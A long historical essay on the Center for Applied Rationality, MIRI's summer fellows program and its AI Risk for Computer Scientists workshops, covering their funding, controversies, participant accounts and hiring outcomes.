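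The lawyer's prediction came at least partly true. In *What’s going on at CFAR?*, Salamon wrote of the old workshops, "I was scared about AI risk, all the time." She had paid most attention to participants who might do good safety research, donate or organise other alumni, and had been too tired to take much interest in skills that CFAR lacked. She thought that she and other leaders had narrowed the alumni community as a result. She also regretted that instructors had claimed more authority than they had earned and tried to do something "to" their guests. The 2016 promises were sensible, but by her account CFAR did not fully keep to their spirit.

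### Open Philanthropy's grants and doubts

Open Philanthropy, the large funder whose advisers had questioned MIRI's research, was also one of CFAR's main supporters. Rice and Naik list six grants, three of them for SPARC and ESPR, the summer programs for teenagers.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 | SPARC |
| July 2016 | $1,035,000 | General support for two years |
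| May 2017 | $340,000 | ESPR |
| January 2018 | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 | General support for two years |
| February 2020 | $375,000 | Exit grant, about a year of running costs |

Open Philanthropy's grants to CFAR total about $3.6 million, a third of it for programs for teenagers. When it made the first general grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations" and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years. The possible exception was the 2015 summer program for MIRI, which it understood had done relatively well at recruiting staff. It renewed its support in 2018 and ended it in 2020.

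CFAR agreed with some of the criticism. In its 2019 progress report, it admitted that it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals and strategy, even to its own staff. It said that people who had long dealt with CFAR still misunderstood its aims.

### Disputes and burnout

In September 2018 CFAR faced criticism over its handling of allegations of sexual harassment and manipulative behavior against Brent Dill, a member of the community. It disbanded the volunteer council that had handled some disputes among alumni, for making poor decisions in the case. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, CFAR's executive director, apologized to the people involved. Rice and Naik quote him as saying that if CFAR had given the council too little support and oversight, "that is our fault and not the fault of the volunteer council members".

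Telleen-Lawton published a postmortem in March 2019. That December, CFAR said it had spent considerable time investigating its mistakes and had changed its rules on hiring, admissions and conduct. The case also hurt CFAR's finances. CFAR raised $759,829 in 2017 but held no fundraiser in 2018. In April 2019 it needed a $150,000 grant to avoid major cuts, which came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a supporter of work on risks to humanity's future.

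On 15 November 2019 four people in Guy Fawkes masks protested at the camp in northern California where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. They had been making accusations against CFAR's leaders for months. Police sent SWAT teams, closed miles of road and arrested the four, and the reunion went ahead the next day. Pete Michaud, a former CFAR executive director, publicly defended Salamon the following month against what he called "untrue and ungrounded accusations".

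CFAR's staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they worked nearly all their waking hours. According to the 2019 progress report, five of the 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019 said burnout was a substantial reason. One former employee, who had replaced a burnt-out colleague and then left fairly burnt out too, doubted that hiring more support staff would have helped. CFAR was considering three-month periods of work with a month off between them.

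In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI, published "My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR", a far less favorable account than the one she had given CFAR in 2017. She took her cue from Zoe Curzi's description of life at Leverage, another organisation with ties to the same community. LessWrong readers argued over the post at length, and one cited CFAR's 2019 report. Salamon later acknowledged that many instructors had had "very hard times", which she likened to the strains on a touring band. She also thought staff had sometimes used CFAR's techniques on one another in unwholesome ways, to get colleagues to push themselves harder.

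### The pause and the return

The pandemic ended residential workshops a few weeks after Open Philanthropy's exit grant, and in June 2020 CFAR announced a sabbatical. Salamon also changed her mind that year about how organisations like hers could do good, coming to believe that people should not make large sacrifices for distant benefits they cannot check for themselves. Apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, CFAR did little in public for five years.

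The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came back in September 2025 as "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to seem like the one official home of the subject. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) announced two pilot workshops for about 25 people each, in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. About two-thirds of the material came from the old curriculum, including the inner simulator and goal factoring. Tickets cost $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. CFAR advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first.

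Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who had left in 2019, wrote in reply that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and had sometimes had other, undisclosed aims. He believed that this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, but he didn't trust some members of the new team to have changed. He gave no details, to avoid doing further damage within the community. One reader objected that the lack of detail made the warning impossible to answer. Another had found CFAR's earlier programs very helpful but thought they had quite often harmed people's thinking by encouraging them to defer to the group.

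Salamon told potential donors about Sabien's warning and said that some old friends and colleagues also had doubts, though most people she heard from were enthusiastic. She thought the November workshop had avoided the old habit of doing things "to" people. Her evidence was mainly that instructors had felt relaxed and participants had found the event friendly. This evidence is encouraging but not independent, and a single workshop would be unlikely to reveal a problem that affected fewer than one participant in 20.

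CFAR no longer tries to recruit people for AI safety, and Salamon has stopped asking for donations on that basis. All its instructors now work part-time. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for four months, and hoped to raise another $200,000 to get comfortably through 2026. It expected to lose a total of about $130,000 on four workshops that year. It also expected to spend about $285,000 on its venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and to earn back roughly $200,000 by renting it out. Salamon wrote that if CFAR could not survive on its new terms, she would close it rather than go back to the old ones. *Upcoming CFAR workshop* (2026) lists the next workshop for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.

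## The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a free residential course that MIRI and CFAR ran every summer from 2015 to 2019. In 2018 they called it the AI Summer Fellows Program. It lasted two to three weeks, far longer than MIRI's weekend workshops, and MIRI used it to train newcomers and find people to hire.

### From application to research

Applications for 2019 closed on 31 March. MIRI interviewed finalists in the first half of April and sent out decisions that month. Participants had to stay on site for the whole program and have no big deadlines just afterwards.

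In its *MSFP 2019 participant application*, MIRI asked applicants to describe a time they had been wrong, explain "embedded agency" as they would to a bright middle schooler, and criticise a technical claim by someone in the field. It suggested Yudkowsky and Garrabrant, among others. MIRI wanted to see how applicants reasoned and did not mind which side they took.

There were also two puzzles about probability. In one, two bags look the same, but one holds two red marbles and the other holds one red and three blue. You pick a bag, draw a marble and see that it is red. What is the chance that the next marble from that bag is also red? A first draw from the all-red bag is always red, while a first draw from the mixed bag is red a quarter of the time, so you are four times as likely to have picked the all-red bag. The mixed bag has no second red marble, so the answer is 80%.

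In the other puzzle, infinitely many beings in an infinite universe each flip a coin. Infinitely many see heads, infinitely many see tails, and infinitely many see the coin land on its side. This doesn't mean that each being has a one in three chance of seeing the coin land on its side, because three infinite groups are not necessarily equal shares. If the beings line up as heads, tails, side, heads, tails, side and so on, a third of the coins are on their sides. But the same beings could line up so that only one coin in 6,000 is. There is no right share until someone specifies how to count.

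The program itself began with CFAR's reasoning techniques, moved on to MIRI's view of AI safety, and ended with several days of research on open questions alongside MIRI staff. According to CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, the organisers wanted to improve four skills:

- understanding what drives one's own thinking, so as to correct for its biases;
- "deconfusion", or noticing where the steps of an argument don't connect, especially in predictions about AI;
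- knowing the field well enough to follow its disagreements and judge its proposals;
- doing original research and making it available to others.

The 2018 list was a little different. The third skill was forecasting how AI would develop and which interventions would help, and the fourth came with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, which are all topics taken directly from the technical agenda. By 2019 the organisers no longer named these topics, though they still wanted people interested in the problems of "Embedded Agency".

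| | 2015 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 7–26 July | 27 June–14 July | 9–24 August |
| Length | 20 days | 18 days | 16 days |
| Place | San Francisco Bay Area | San Francisco Bay Area | CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay |
| Intended for | People with mathematical ability, with no formal prerequisites | People who wanted to make headway on AI alignment | Mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in alignment |

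The first program was a last-minute idea. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates Salamon's announcement to 28 April 2015, ten weeks before the start. Some people who wanted to come had already made plans for the summer, and the organisers would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. The second program, described in MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), was smaller and lasted two weeks. It began two days after MIRI's colloquium ended and focused on MIRI's active research projects.

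### How selective it was

MIRI received about 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and over 170 for 30 places in 2018 (MIRI 2018). If every place went to an applicant, the acceptance rate fell from about 40% to under 18%. Six MIRI interns also attended in 2018. If they took six of the 30 places, the acceptance rate for outside applicants was about 14%.

Applications more than tripled while places rose by half. MIRI's biggest hiring push, then under way, the removal of its name from the 2018 program, and growing interest in AI safety may all have contributed to the rise in applications, but the figures don't separate their effects. MIRI called the 2018 applicants "extremely strong". The lower acceptance rate doesn't show that the people admitted were better, though, because many of the extra applicants may have been poorly suited. It also doesn't measure whether the teaching worked.

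The timing also kept some people away. A researcher replying to MIRI's 2018 announcement said they would have been interested, but the program clashed with three major AI conferences. The organisers answered that academic calendars and staff availability had left them little choice, and promised to consider the conferences the next year. The clash mattered because the field was short of the kind of people who go to those conferences. Open Philanthropy had raised a related concern when it explained its 2016 grant to CFAR, citing a risk that CFAR would mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

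### Scott Garrabrant

Garrabrant was the program's clearest success. When he arrived in July 2015, he had a year left in his mathematics PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he was applying ideas from theoretical computer science to counting problems. He had not decided whether to take a postdoctoral job in that field or work for MIRI.

When the program began, Garrabrant had already solved the Benford test and attended a MIRI workshop that summer. He continued to produce results afterward, and by the end of August MIRI had announced that it was hiring him. MIRI described him as one of the program's most impressive attendees and noted his steady run of new results on its research forum. Its review of the year lists three papers with Garrabrant as lead author, on the Benford test, on keeping probabilities logically consistent, and on learning to make predictions when the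 answers may arrive after any length of delay. He also worked on logical counterfactuals and on cooperation in games.

Garrabrant told CFAR that the program made him commit to MIRI and finish his PhD in five months. He credited the people around him, who got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to "graduate at a weird time". He joined MIRI's staff in December.

Garrabrant guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken a postdoctoral job instead. The delay would have mattered because the central idea of logical induction came to him in February 2016, two months after he started at MIRI. He might have had the same idea as a student, since he had been thinking about the problem since 2013, but he would have been finishing a thesis on something else. Soares considered the result MIRI's most important in five years. Answering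 questions for MIRI in 2016, he recalled saying that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of the big open problems within five years. Garrabrant then promptly made progress on two of them, or perhaps three.

Garrabrant's other papers were less well received. Open Philanthropy judged the MIRI papers it had reviewed "technically unimpressive". In a discussion titled *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, a member of MIRI's staff thought this referred mainly to the papers on delayed answers and on logical consistency. The proof for the paper on delayed answers had taken less than a week. The staff member agreed that the results were easy once someone was looking for them, but thought it was impressive that Garrabrant had got that far.

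MIRI reported in 2016 that the first program had led to "multiple new hires". Its reports clearly link only one full-time hire, Garrabrant, to the program. MIRI may have counted part-time researchers such as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also attended in 2015 and became a paid research associate that year. He was already a graduate student interested in AI safety, but had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. He told CFAR that the program made him realise he did not have to wait for permission.

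Eric Bruylant, another 2015 participant, joined a startup instead of becoming a researcher. The startup, Arbital, was building a website for discussing complicated topics, and he had met one of its founders during his stay. He described the attitude of CFAR's people as "the exact opposite of learned helplessness" and doubted that he would have changed so much without them.

### The writing days

The later programs are better documented because the organisers set aside a day near the end for everyone to write up an idea for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects 28 posts by 24 people from 10 July 2018. The following year, participants wrote 34 posts in under 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1*.

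Several of the 2018 writers went on to work in the field. Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse all posted that day, as did Garrabrant, by then on MIRI's staff. Less than a year later these four and Chris van Merwijk published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its designers trained it on. For example, a system trained on mazes whose exits are all painted green might learn to find exits or to find green things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with a green wall. The problem of making the learned goal match the intended one became known as inner alignment.

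The program probably helped bring these people together, and MIRI thought the 2018 program had been better than earlier ones at starting collaborations. But they also had other things in common. Hubinger was a MIRI intern that summer too, and CHAI (2018) lists him at a weekend workshop in August for interns from the two institutes. Filan (2021), interviewing him about the paper in February 2021, introduced him as a MIRI research fellow. By then Hubinger was mentoring newcomers himself.

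Alex Appel, whose name appears on the same August list, posted on the 2018 writing day about counterfactuals. He later worked with Vanessa Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Roughly, the reasoner uses a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. If you know only that between 40% and 60% of the balls in an urn are red, you value a bet that pays $10 on red at $4. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) named infra-Bayesianism as one of that year's two most interesting pieces of public work. The other was Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, developed by Garrabrant, who was also a former participant.

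Linda Linsefors, who wrote three posts that day, later became a mentor at the AFFINE seminar. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel became one of the organisers at Iliad. The program set out to find researchers for MIRI, but some of its alumni have done a lot for the field outside MIRI.

*AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists four posts by John Wentworth. In one, he set out to prove a converse to Garrabrant's result, namely that any reasoner meeting the standard of logical induction behaves like some market of traders with exactly the same prices.

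Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became well known for forecasting AI progress, wrote about "commitment races". In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to visibly throw away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An agent that understands this has a reason to commit early, before it has thought the situation through. If both commit, they crash. This was the most popular of that day's posts with readers, and Kokotajlo also wrote the second most popular. In 2018, by contrast, the top two posts were by Garrabrant and Demski, who already worked for MIRI. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called the program "very successful" and highlighted posts by Wentworth and Kokotajlo.

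The posts from the writing days are better evidence than the testimonials, because anyone can read and judge them. But forum votes are a crude measure, and a post written in a day is only a start.

### Did the rationality classes add anything?

A program like this can help by picking able people, by putting them in a house with MIRI's researchers, and by teaching them something. MIRI's weekend workshops already did the first two. The CFAR classes made the fellows program unusual, so it matters whether they were worth several days of everyone's time.

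Benson-Tilsen thought several techniques from the classes, including double crux, had improved his research, and he valued a broader habit of examining how he worked. Garrabrant also credited the classes, reporting that he spent more time thinking about his research process and had used double crux on his own to find a new way of looking at a problem. MIRI advertised the 2016 program as a way to develop "new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions" as well as a crash course in its research.

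These accounts come from CFAR's own case studies, which were meant to show its impact, so they are almost certain to be favorable. Both men were also already doing research in the field, or close to it, before they arrived. Garrabrant explained his change of plans by talking about the people around him, and a retreat without classes could have brought them together too. CHAI's brief account of Daniel Filan's visit in 2018 similarly mentions only discussions of alignment problems with MIRI's researchers and people early in their careers.

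Less favorable accounts from participants in this program are harder to find. The closest thing is Salamon's later regret about how CFAR's instructors had treated their guests. She was writing about CFAR's workshops in general, but its instructors also taught the fellows.

MIRI judged the 2018 program more mathematical than the 2017 one, and more successful both at engaging with alignment problems and at starting collaborations. This might mean that research did more good than reasoning exercises, but MIRI also chose the 2018 group from more than three times as many applicants, so better participants could explain the whole difference.

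In 2018 the organisers turned away about 140 people, some of whom must have been close calls. They could have learned more about the program's effects by drawing lots for the last ten places and comparing what the winners and losers were doing two years later. CFAR objected to a large trial of its workshops because some applicants would have to wait, but that hardly applies to a program that was going to reject most applicants anyway. With so few people the result would have been rough, and it would have measured the effect of the whole program, not just the classes. Even following up with the people on the waiting list would have been more informative than asking alumni to guess.

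Funders had a separate doubt, about whether recruiting for MIRI was valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* cites the 2015 program as a plausible example of CFAR's success. When it decided on the grant, Open Philanthropy guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. After completing a review of five of MIRI's best recent papers, it lowered its estimate substantially but remained "quite unsure". It gave MIRI $500,000 after that review, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a later two-year grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI, with a summer fellows program among the planned activities.

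### Why it stopped

The 2019 program was the last. MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and CFAR began its sabbatical that June. A residential course for a few dozen people was not feasible that summer.

There was no program in 2020 because of the pandemic, and it never came back. By the time residential events were possible again, neither MIRI nor CFAR had much reason to restart it. MIRI's December 2020 update did not mention the program. MIRI was giving up on much of the research it had begun in 2017, some of its staff were leaving, and it was considering a move away from Berkeley. It no longer knew what it would work on, so it had little use for a large recruiting program. CFAR had lost its largest regular funder and was rethinking whether it wanted to recruit for anyone.

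### Fellowships in 2025 and 2026

The closest successor to the MIRI Summer Fellows Program is a fellowship run by Dovetail, Altair's research group. It began as a second version of a project Altair had led at AI Safety Camp, which organises small research teams. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the main changes were that the fellows were paid, were more committed to agent foundations, and could have their time doubled.

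Dovetail's later rounds have received money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. In 2025 Dovetail offered ten weeks of graduate-level mathematics, with a possible extension to a full year, to a group of about four to six people, and keen undergraduates could apply. Because of its funding, the 2026 round, with a deadline of 17 May, was open only to people living in the UK. The work is mostly remote and part-time places are available, according to the listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*. One fellow who started in November 2025 is trying to extend earlier results on which agents must contain a model of their world.

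Dovetail takes far fewer people than MSFP did but keeps them much longer. MSFP's thirty people over 18 days amounted to about 77 person-weeks, while Dovetail's four to six people over ten weeks amount to 40 to 60. The smaller total seems a reasonable trade for more time per person in a subject where newcomers have often struggled to get past reading.

MATS is by far the biggest fellowship in AI safety. It pairs newcomers with established researchers. MATS counted 446 fellows over its first four years, about 80% of whom now work directly in AI safety or security. For summer 2026 it offered 12 weeks, a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals, and said about three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to 12 months. In autumn 2026, when MATS moved to three cohorts a year, fellows got ten weeks at $5,000 a month. The summer program covered alignment, interpretability, security and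 governance but had no separate stream for agent foundations, so a fellow who wanted to work on it would need to find a mentor who did too.

MIRI also has a fellowship again, but in technical governance. Its Technical Governance Team planned a small program for early 2026, with eight weeks of full-time work at $1,200 a week, mostly remote after an opening week in Berkeley. People who want residential teaching in agent foundations now go to the Iliad Intensive or AFFINE's seminar.

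## AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and the hiring of engineers

MIRI ran its summer fellowship mainly for mathematicians, but from 2017 it also wanted programmers. In February 2018, MIRI and CFAR began running short workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) to find them. Most of MIRI's new research staff soon came from these workshops. The pandemic stopped the workshops in early 2020, and by the time it eased, MIRI had given up most of the research that needed programmers.

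### Why MIRI wanted programmers

In its fundraiser at the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) aimed to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers, which would roughly double the research team. MIRI had begun new research that involved trying ideas out in code, and it expected good programmers to be easier to find than mathematicians who could work independently on unsolved problems. Until then it had planned to grow slowly and level off at 13 to 17 researchers.

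MIRI had already run trials in summer 2017 for people who wanted to become research engineers. It hired Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google for four years, and Nick Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search startup and had attended the first summer fellows program.

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained the new research in general terms. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting system may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a way to build powerful systems that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but designed from the beginning to be understandable. One question was whether there is a reliable way to limit the amount of search that happens inside a system that is itself searching for solutions. The work grew out of separate ideas from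 Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner about three years earlier.

MIRI's staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematics, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. A type tells the computer what kind of data a piece of a program handles. A function that returns the first item of a list will fail if the list is empty, but some advanced type systems let a programmer specify that the list must have at least one item. The compiler then rejects any code that might supply an empty list, so a program that passes the check is proven free of this particular failure. This appealed to researchers who wanted systems they could reason about.

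Soares thought the new research, like agent foundations, aimed to reduce confusion about what an intelligent system is and how to direct one. He told readers who weren't excited by logical induction that they probably wouldn't like the new work either. MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up its research. Soares wanted people as capable as Google's better programmers, but they didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. MIRI continued to hire for agent foundations, but at a much slower pace (MIRI 2018).

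One obstacle was MIRI's decision to keep most of its new results private. Soares expected this to make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. Programmers could not read the work to judge its quality, so they had to rely more on meeting the people who did it, which the workshops let them do.

### "CFAR for ML"

CFAR had run a similar workshop once before, in September 2016, paid for by the Future of Life Institute grant mentioned above. CFAR's staff called it "CFAR for ML" (machine learning). The plan, described in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016), was to teach thinking skills to 45 of the most promising AI students and keep in touch with them afterward.

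About 23 people seem to have taken part in the 2016 event. One of CFAR's organisers later described it as a one-off experiment that combined most of an ordinary CFAR workshop with a final day of discussion about AI alignment. MIRI did not help run it. The AIRCS workshops had smaller groups, more one-to-one conversation and much more about AI. A 2016 participant nevertheless recognised much of the earlier event in a description of a later workshop, and had gone home similarly confused.

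### Four days at Bodega Bay

According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI covered AIRCS guests' food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world. Guests met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and drove together for two hours to CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast half an hour's walk from the Pacific. They stayed for four or five days. An organiser said the workshops usually had about 15 guests, while one guest counted about 20.

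MIRI recruited heavily among functional programmers, who use languages such as Haskell, because it thought their way of thinking suited the problem. Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, decided who could attend the workshops. Soares joked that they were open only to people whom Shlegeris "arbitrarily deems" probably good enough to meet MIRI's technical standard for hiring. Despite the name, mathematicians and physicists came too. At one workshop, some guests knew the research papers well enough to cite them in conversation, while others had come out of curiosity and knew almost nothing about the subject.

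CFAR's *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) describes the curriculum as roughly half reasoning techniques and half material on the alignment problem. Most of what is known about the timetable comes from Arthur, a French logic researcher who attended while applying to MIRI and wrote about it on LessWrong in 2020. Sessions lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks between them. The instructors split the participants into halves, thirds or quarters and repeated each class until everyone had taken it. The changing groups let participants get to know one another and talk with the teacher, but Arthur found that instructors often ran out of time to help everyone with the exercises.

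The reasoning classes covered CFAR techniques such as the inner simulator and double crux. Guests practised them on either a question about AI or a problem in their own lives. Arthur didn't know how to begin on a question about AI, so he chose personal problems.

Guests also did a lot of "circling", a guided group conversation in which people talk about what they are feeling at that moment. Arthur's workshop had two circles in small groups over the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. The instructors said that no two circles are alike and that guests would not really learn what circling was from these few. Arthur, used to exercises with right and wrong answers, couldn't tell whether he was doing it properly. Another guest asked why they were circling when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. The question seems fair, and Arthur recalled no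 answer that satisfied him.

The sessions on AI relied heavily on argument. In one, Shlegeris compared the computing power of brains with that of machines. He then asked the guests what was wrong with concluding that a big enough computer could already imitate a person, and that a later one could replay the evolution of intelligence. As a rough illustration of the comparison, a human brain has about 100 billion neurons. If each has 1,000 connections and fires 100 times a second, the brain passes about 10¹⁶ signals a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2019 could do more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

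Arthur answered that a simulation would also need the brains' surroundings and the ways they interact. He kept a stronger objection to himself. He had taught beginners to program, and the argument reminded him of students who couldn't see why their code didn't work when he couldn't see why they had expected it to. Programs fail unless someone has worked out in detail how they should work, and a fast enough computer doesn't supply that knowledge. The comparison may still be useful as a rough guide to when the hardware will be sufficient, but it doesn't help much in predicting when anyone will know what to run on it.

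Anna Salamon led a session in which guests listed reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They said it might help someone build dangerous AI sooner, or that some people would panic and be unable to do anything. In a December 2019 Q&A about CFAR, Salamon said that taking the prospect of superhuman AI seriously was typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion. She had seen people become unsure whether they could still spend money on themselves, or unable to enjoy a day at the beach with friends because nothing their friends talked about seemed to matter. She wanted the workshops to help people think about the subject without losing their common sense. Many guests came to several workshops, with months of ordinary life in between to absorb what they had heard.

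Guests also ran sessions. At Arthur's workshop, these included some Haskell programming and a talk on category theory and quantum circuits. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer on MIRI's staff, talked at length about programming language theory. Arthur found much of the small talk more technical than the classes.

### One applicant's route

Arthur applied after Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post from February 2019 in which Shlegeris encouraged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI. He hoped for an internship. The process had five stages:

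1. He took an online programming quiz, which he found very easy.
2. He had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first was about his background and his interest in MIRI. The second was a technical interview with a short programming exercise, and he got some of the answers wrong.
3. He did a programming task that took 14 hours over two days. MIRI paid him for it, at a rate that earned him more in two hours than a doctoral student in France earns in a day.
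4. He attended an AIRCS workshop in California.
5. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go any further with him for the time being.

Arthur liked much of this. No employer had ever paid him to take a test, and he enjoyed the workshop enough to ask that people not read his account as a complaint. But he found it very awkward that an event which asked guests to be open about themselves was also part of his job interview. He had to talk about his feelings in the circles in front of people who might decide whether to hire him. He needed a personal problem for the exercises, and his biggest was that he had no salary. The instructor helping him with it might later give MIRI an opinion of him. The organisers asked him for written feedback on the last day, before he knew whether he had the internship.

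A MIRI staff member advised Arthur to treat the workshop as a chance to socialise and perhaps make contacts. On a trip to the beach, Arthur raised the problem with Shlegeris, who understood it but said he could do nothing about it. Arthur suggested that MIRI at least warn applicants beforehand.

Shlegeris, Salamon and Kmett all replied to Arthur's account. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had been decisive. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but had thought it worth finding out, and it hadn't worked out. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. He thought he usually warned applicants, and disputed that circling meant being as honest as possible. Arthur answered that he might have forgotten a warning, but would have liked to hear Shlegeris's guess before coming.

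Salamon said that CFAR ran the workshops jointly with MIRI and hoped that guests would go on to various careers in AI safety. She thanked Arthur for describing what had distressed him and said the organisers were slowly improving the format in response to comments like his. Kmett was sorry that the application had failed, because Arthur's knowledge of logic and automata was exactly what Kmett needed at the time. Kmett had been to eight or ten of the workshops. He wanted to protect his reputation among functional programmers and learn how to talk to them about AI risk without giving them the wrong idea of MIRI.

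Some details in Arthur's account were wrong. He thought Salamon was telling guests not to discuss AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it, but she was describing her own practice. He also wrote that a speaker who had tried to simulate a worm's nervous system was now glad that nobody had succeeded. The speaker replied that he had never believed this and wished more neuroscientists were working on it. Arthur said he was alarmed by how much he had misremembered.

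But his main point stands, because Shlegeris agreed with the facts behind it. Someone who wants a job from the people in the room cannot speak freely to them, however kind they are. MIRI had a good reason to use the workshops for hiring, since four days show more about how a person thinks than an interview does. But it could have kept the people who led the circles out of its hiring decisions, or excused applicants from the personal exercises. A reader who had attended many similar events thought most people in Arthur's position had an easier time. The same reader thought it was common in this community to mix friendship with job-hunting, and didn't know what to do about it.

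Arthur also never found out what the job was. After every class he still didn't know what a programmer could do about AI alignment, or why MIRI wanted to hire programmers. By then he felt it would be in bad taste to ask. This was probably inevitable to some extent, because MIRI kept its research private and so asked applicants to commit to work it could not describe to them.

### How many people MIRI hired

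MIRI's forecasts moved up and down, but it came close to its target.

| When | Research staff added since the end of 2017 | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 0 | About 10 by the end of 2019 |
| November 2018 | 2 | 10 was still "doable (though ambitious)" |
| Review of 2018 | 3 | Most likely 6 to 8 by the end of 2019 |
| December 2019 | 8, with a ninth due in February 2020 | About 10 more by the end of 2021 |

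According to MIRI (2019), the ninth recruit would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. The three who joined in 2018 were Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett. Those who joined in 2019 included Jeremy Schlatter, a programmer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Rafe Kennedy, who had worked at a data science startup.

Not all of them worked on the new research. Kmett split his time between helping MIRI recruit and his own project, a programming language for writing complicated programs with reliable properties. MIRI (2018) did not count this as part of its core research. The longtime donor Jaan Tallinn initially funded his post. Evan Hubinger, also recruited in 2019, had trained as a programmer but continued to work on inner alignment.

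MIRI found engineers harder to hire than it had hoped. In November 2018 Shlegeris wrote that MIRI would hire dozens if it could and would probably hire about ten over the following year. A year later, answering questions on the EA Forum, he said that it had hired around five. He had come to think that MIRI needed to be more selective, because the work was so abstract that small differences in ability led to large differences in output. MIRI also had few managers, so its engineers had to choose their own work, which required them to understand the whole project. He now preferred to offer internships or trials before full-time jobs, which slowed hiring further.

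These reasons weaken the original argument for hiring engineers. MIRI had expected to need less exceptional people once it no longer depended on independent mathematicians, but it ended up looking for programmers who were exceptionally good at abstraction and could direct their own research. But Shlegeris added that MIRI sometimes hired people who knew no Haskell, and that better management might have let it use a wider range of engineers.

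MIRI also paid to bring people up to its standard. In 2018 it hosted nine research interns for an average of two and a half months each, which cost about $170,000 more than it had planned to spend on internships and similar programs. It wanted to hire three of them. It also used money from Open Philanthropy to pay two people to retrain for several months for work on AI alignment. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) also lists workshops for computer scientists among the activities that its February 2019 grant to MIRI would support.

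### What the workshops produced

MIRI and CFAR ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported that one participant from that year had joined full-time, four had become interns, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. By the end of 2019, MIRI had hired six workshop participants in all, so at most about half of those ten could have joined by then.

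In August 2019, CFAR (2019) reported that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part. That December, CFAR counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and judged that the workshops had contributed to nine of these moves. Some had gone to organizations other than MIRI, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's alignment team and the AI safety nonprofit Ought. Three of the 12 had since left, two of them from internships.

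If half of the 2019 workshops had taken place by August, there had been 12 in total, and with 15 to 20 guests each they had filled 180 to 240 seats. Eight jobs is one for every 23 to 30 seats, or 3–4%. Counting only the four or so people who gave the workshops substantial credit, the rate is one for every 45 to 60 seats, or one for every three workshops. The December figures give a rate similar to the first, since 16 workshops filled 240 to 320 seats and nine moves is one for every 27 to 36 seats.

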